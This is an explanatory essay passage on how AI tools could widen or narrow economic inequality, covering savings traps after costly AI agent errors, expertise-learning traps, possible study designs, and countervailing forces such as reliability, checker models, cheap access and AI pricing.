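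Suppose the household with $8,000 uses the agent once a year and saves nothing else. After eight successes it has $12,000, so one failure no longer pushes it below $6,700. The chance of at least one failure in those eight uses is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34 percent. Two identical households with the same AI tool could end up with very different wealth because one was unlucky early on.

This is a trap only if the unlucky household can't recover. If it can save $500 a year from wages, it will be able to use the agent again after about seven and a half years. If rent and debt payments take everything it earns, it may never be able to. It could still ask a free chatbot small questions, so the trap would affect only costly tasks.

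Hidalgo-Pérez describes a different trap, in which workers lack time to learn. Expertise loses value as AI advances, so workers must keep learning if they are to supervise the AI. Under the model's settings, workers who can spend only 8 percent of their time learning eventually fall to an expertise score of about 0.22, far below the 0.54 at which AI starts to help them. Staying at 0.54 would take about 29 percent of their time. Over ten simulated years, real wages rise by 13.5 percent for experts with resources and fall by 28.7 percent for vulnerable workers, raising the wage ratio between the two groups from 1.33 to 2.12.

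To detect a trap, researchers would need to follow households for several years before and after a costly AI mistake. They would compare households that suffered the same loss but had different savings, and check who stopped using AI and whether their incomes stayed lower. People who quit because the tool was bad for them would not be trapped, so the study would also need to estimate what people lost by quitting.

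The clearest test would be to refund the losses of some households, chosen at random. If refunded households returned to AI and their incomes recovered while the others' did not, the loss of savings would be the likely cause. If both groups still avoided AI, distrust would be a better explanation. Nobody seems to have run such a test.

### Forces that could narrow the gap

More reliable AI would make this trap much less common. If the loan agent failed once in 200 tasks instead of once in 20, the household with $8,000 would have only about a 2.5 percent chance of an early failure that forced it to stop.

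A second AI that checked the first could have a similar effect. If it caught 80 percent of the original agent's errors at no cost, the chance would be about 5 percent. In Hidalgo-Pérez's model, the split between workers disappears if supervising AI costs nothing. But a checker that tends to miss the same errors as the first model would catch far fewer. Neither improvement would help someone whose agent works properly but bargains badly, as the weaker agents did in Project Deal.

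Cheap AI also helps people who previously had no service at all. A free tool that helps a tenant stop an eviction may preserve far more of the tenant's wealth than a slightly better contract adds to a rich household's. That gain lasts even if the tenant invests nothing, because avoiding a move and new debts leaves more money in every later month. This may be the strongest reason to expect AI to narrow some gaps, though it depends on the advice being right.

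Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, argues that higher pay for people who benefit from AI can also benefit low-wage workers (reported in Bove, 2026). For example, if a consultant earns more and eats out more often, restaurants may hire more staff. This could raise low wages without closing the gap, since the consultant's pay might rise faster.

AI prices may not stay low. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* suggests that AI companies may be charging little now to grow quickly. Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, model a country that buys AI from a powerful foreign supplier. Cheap AI can push workers into other jobs and lower their wages there. If the supplier later raises its price, the workers may not get their old jobs back, and the goods they buy can become more expensive, which the authors call "double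 harm". This result depends on profits leaving the country and on how well other industries can absorb displaced workers, so it is less likely where AI companies compete hard or governments help people move into productive jobs.
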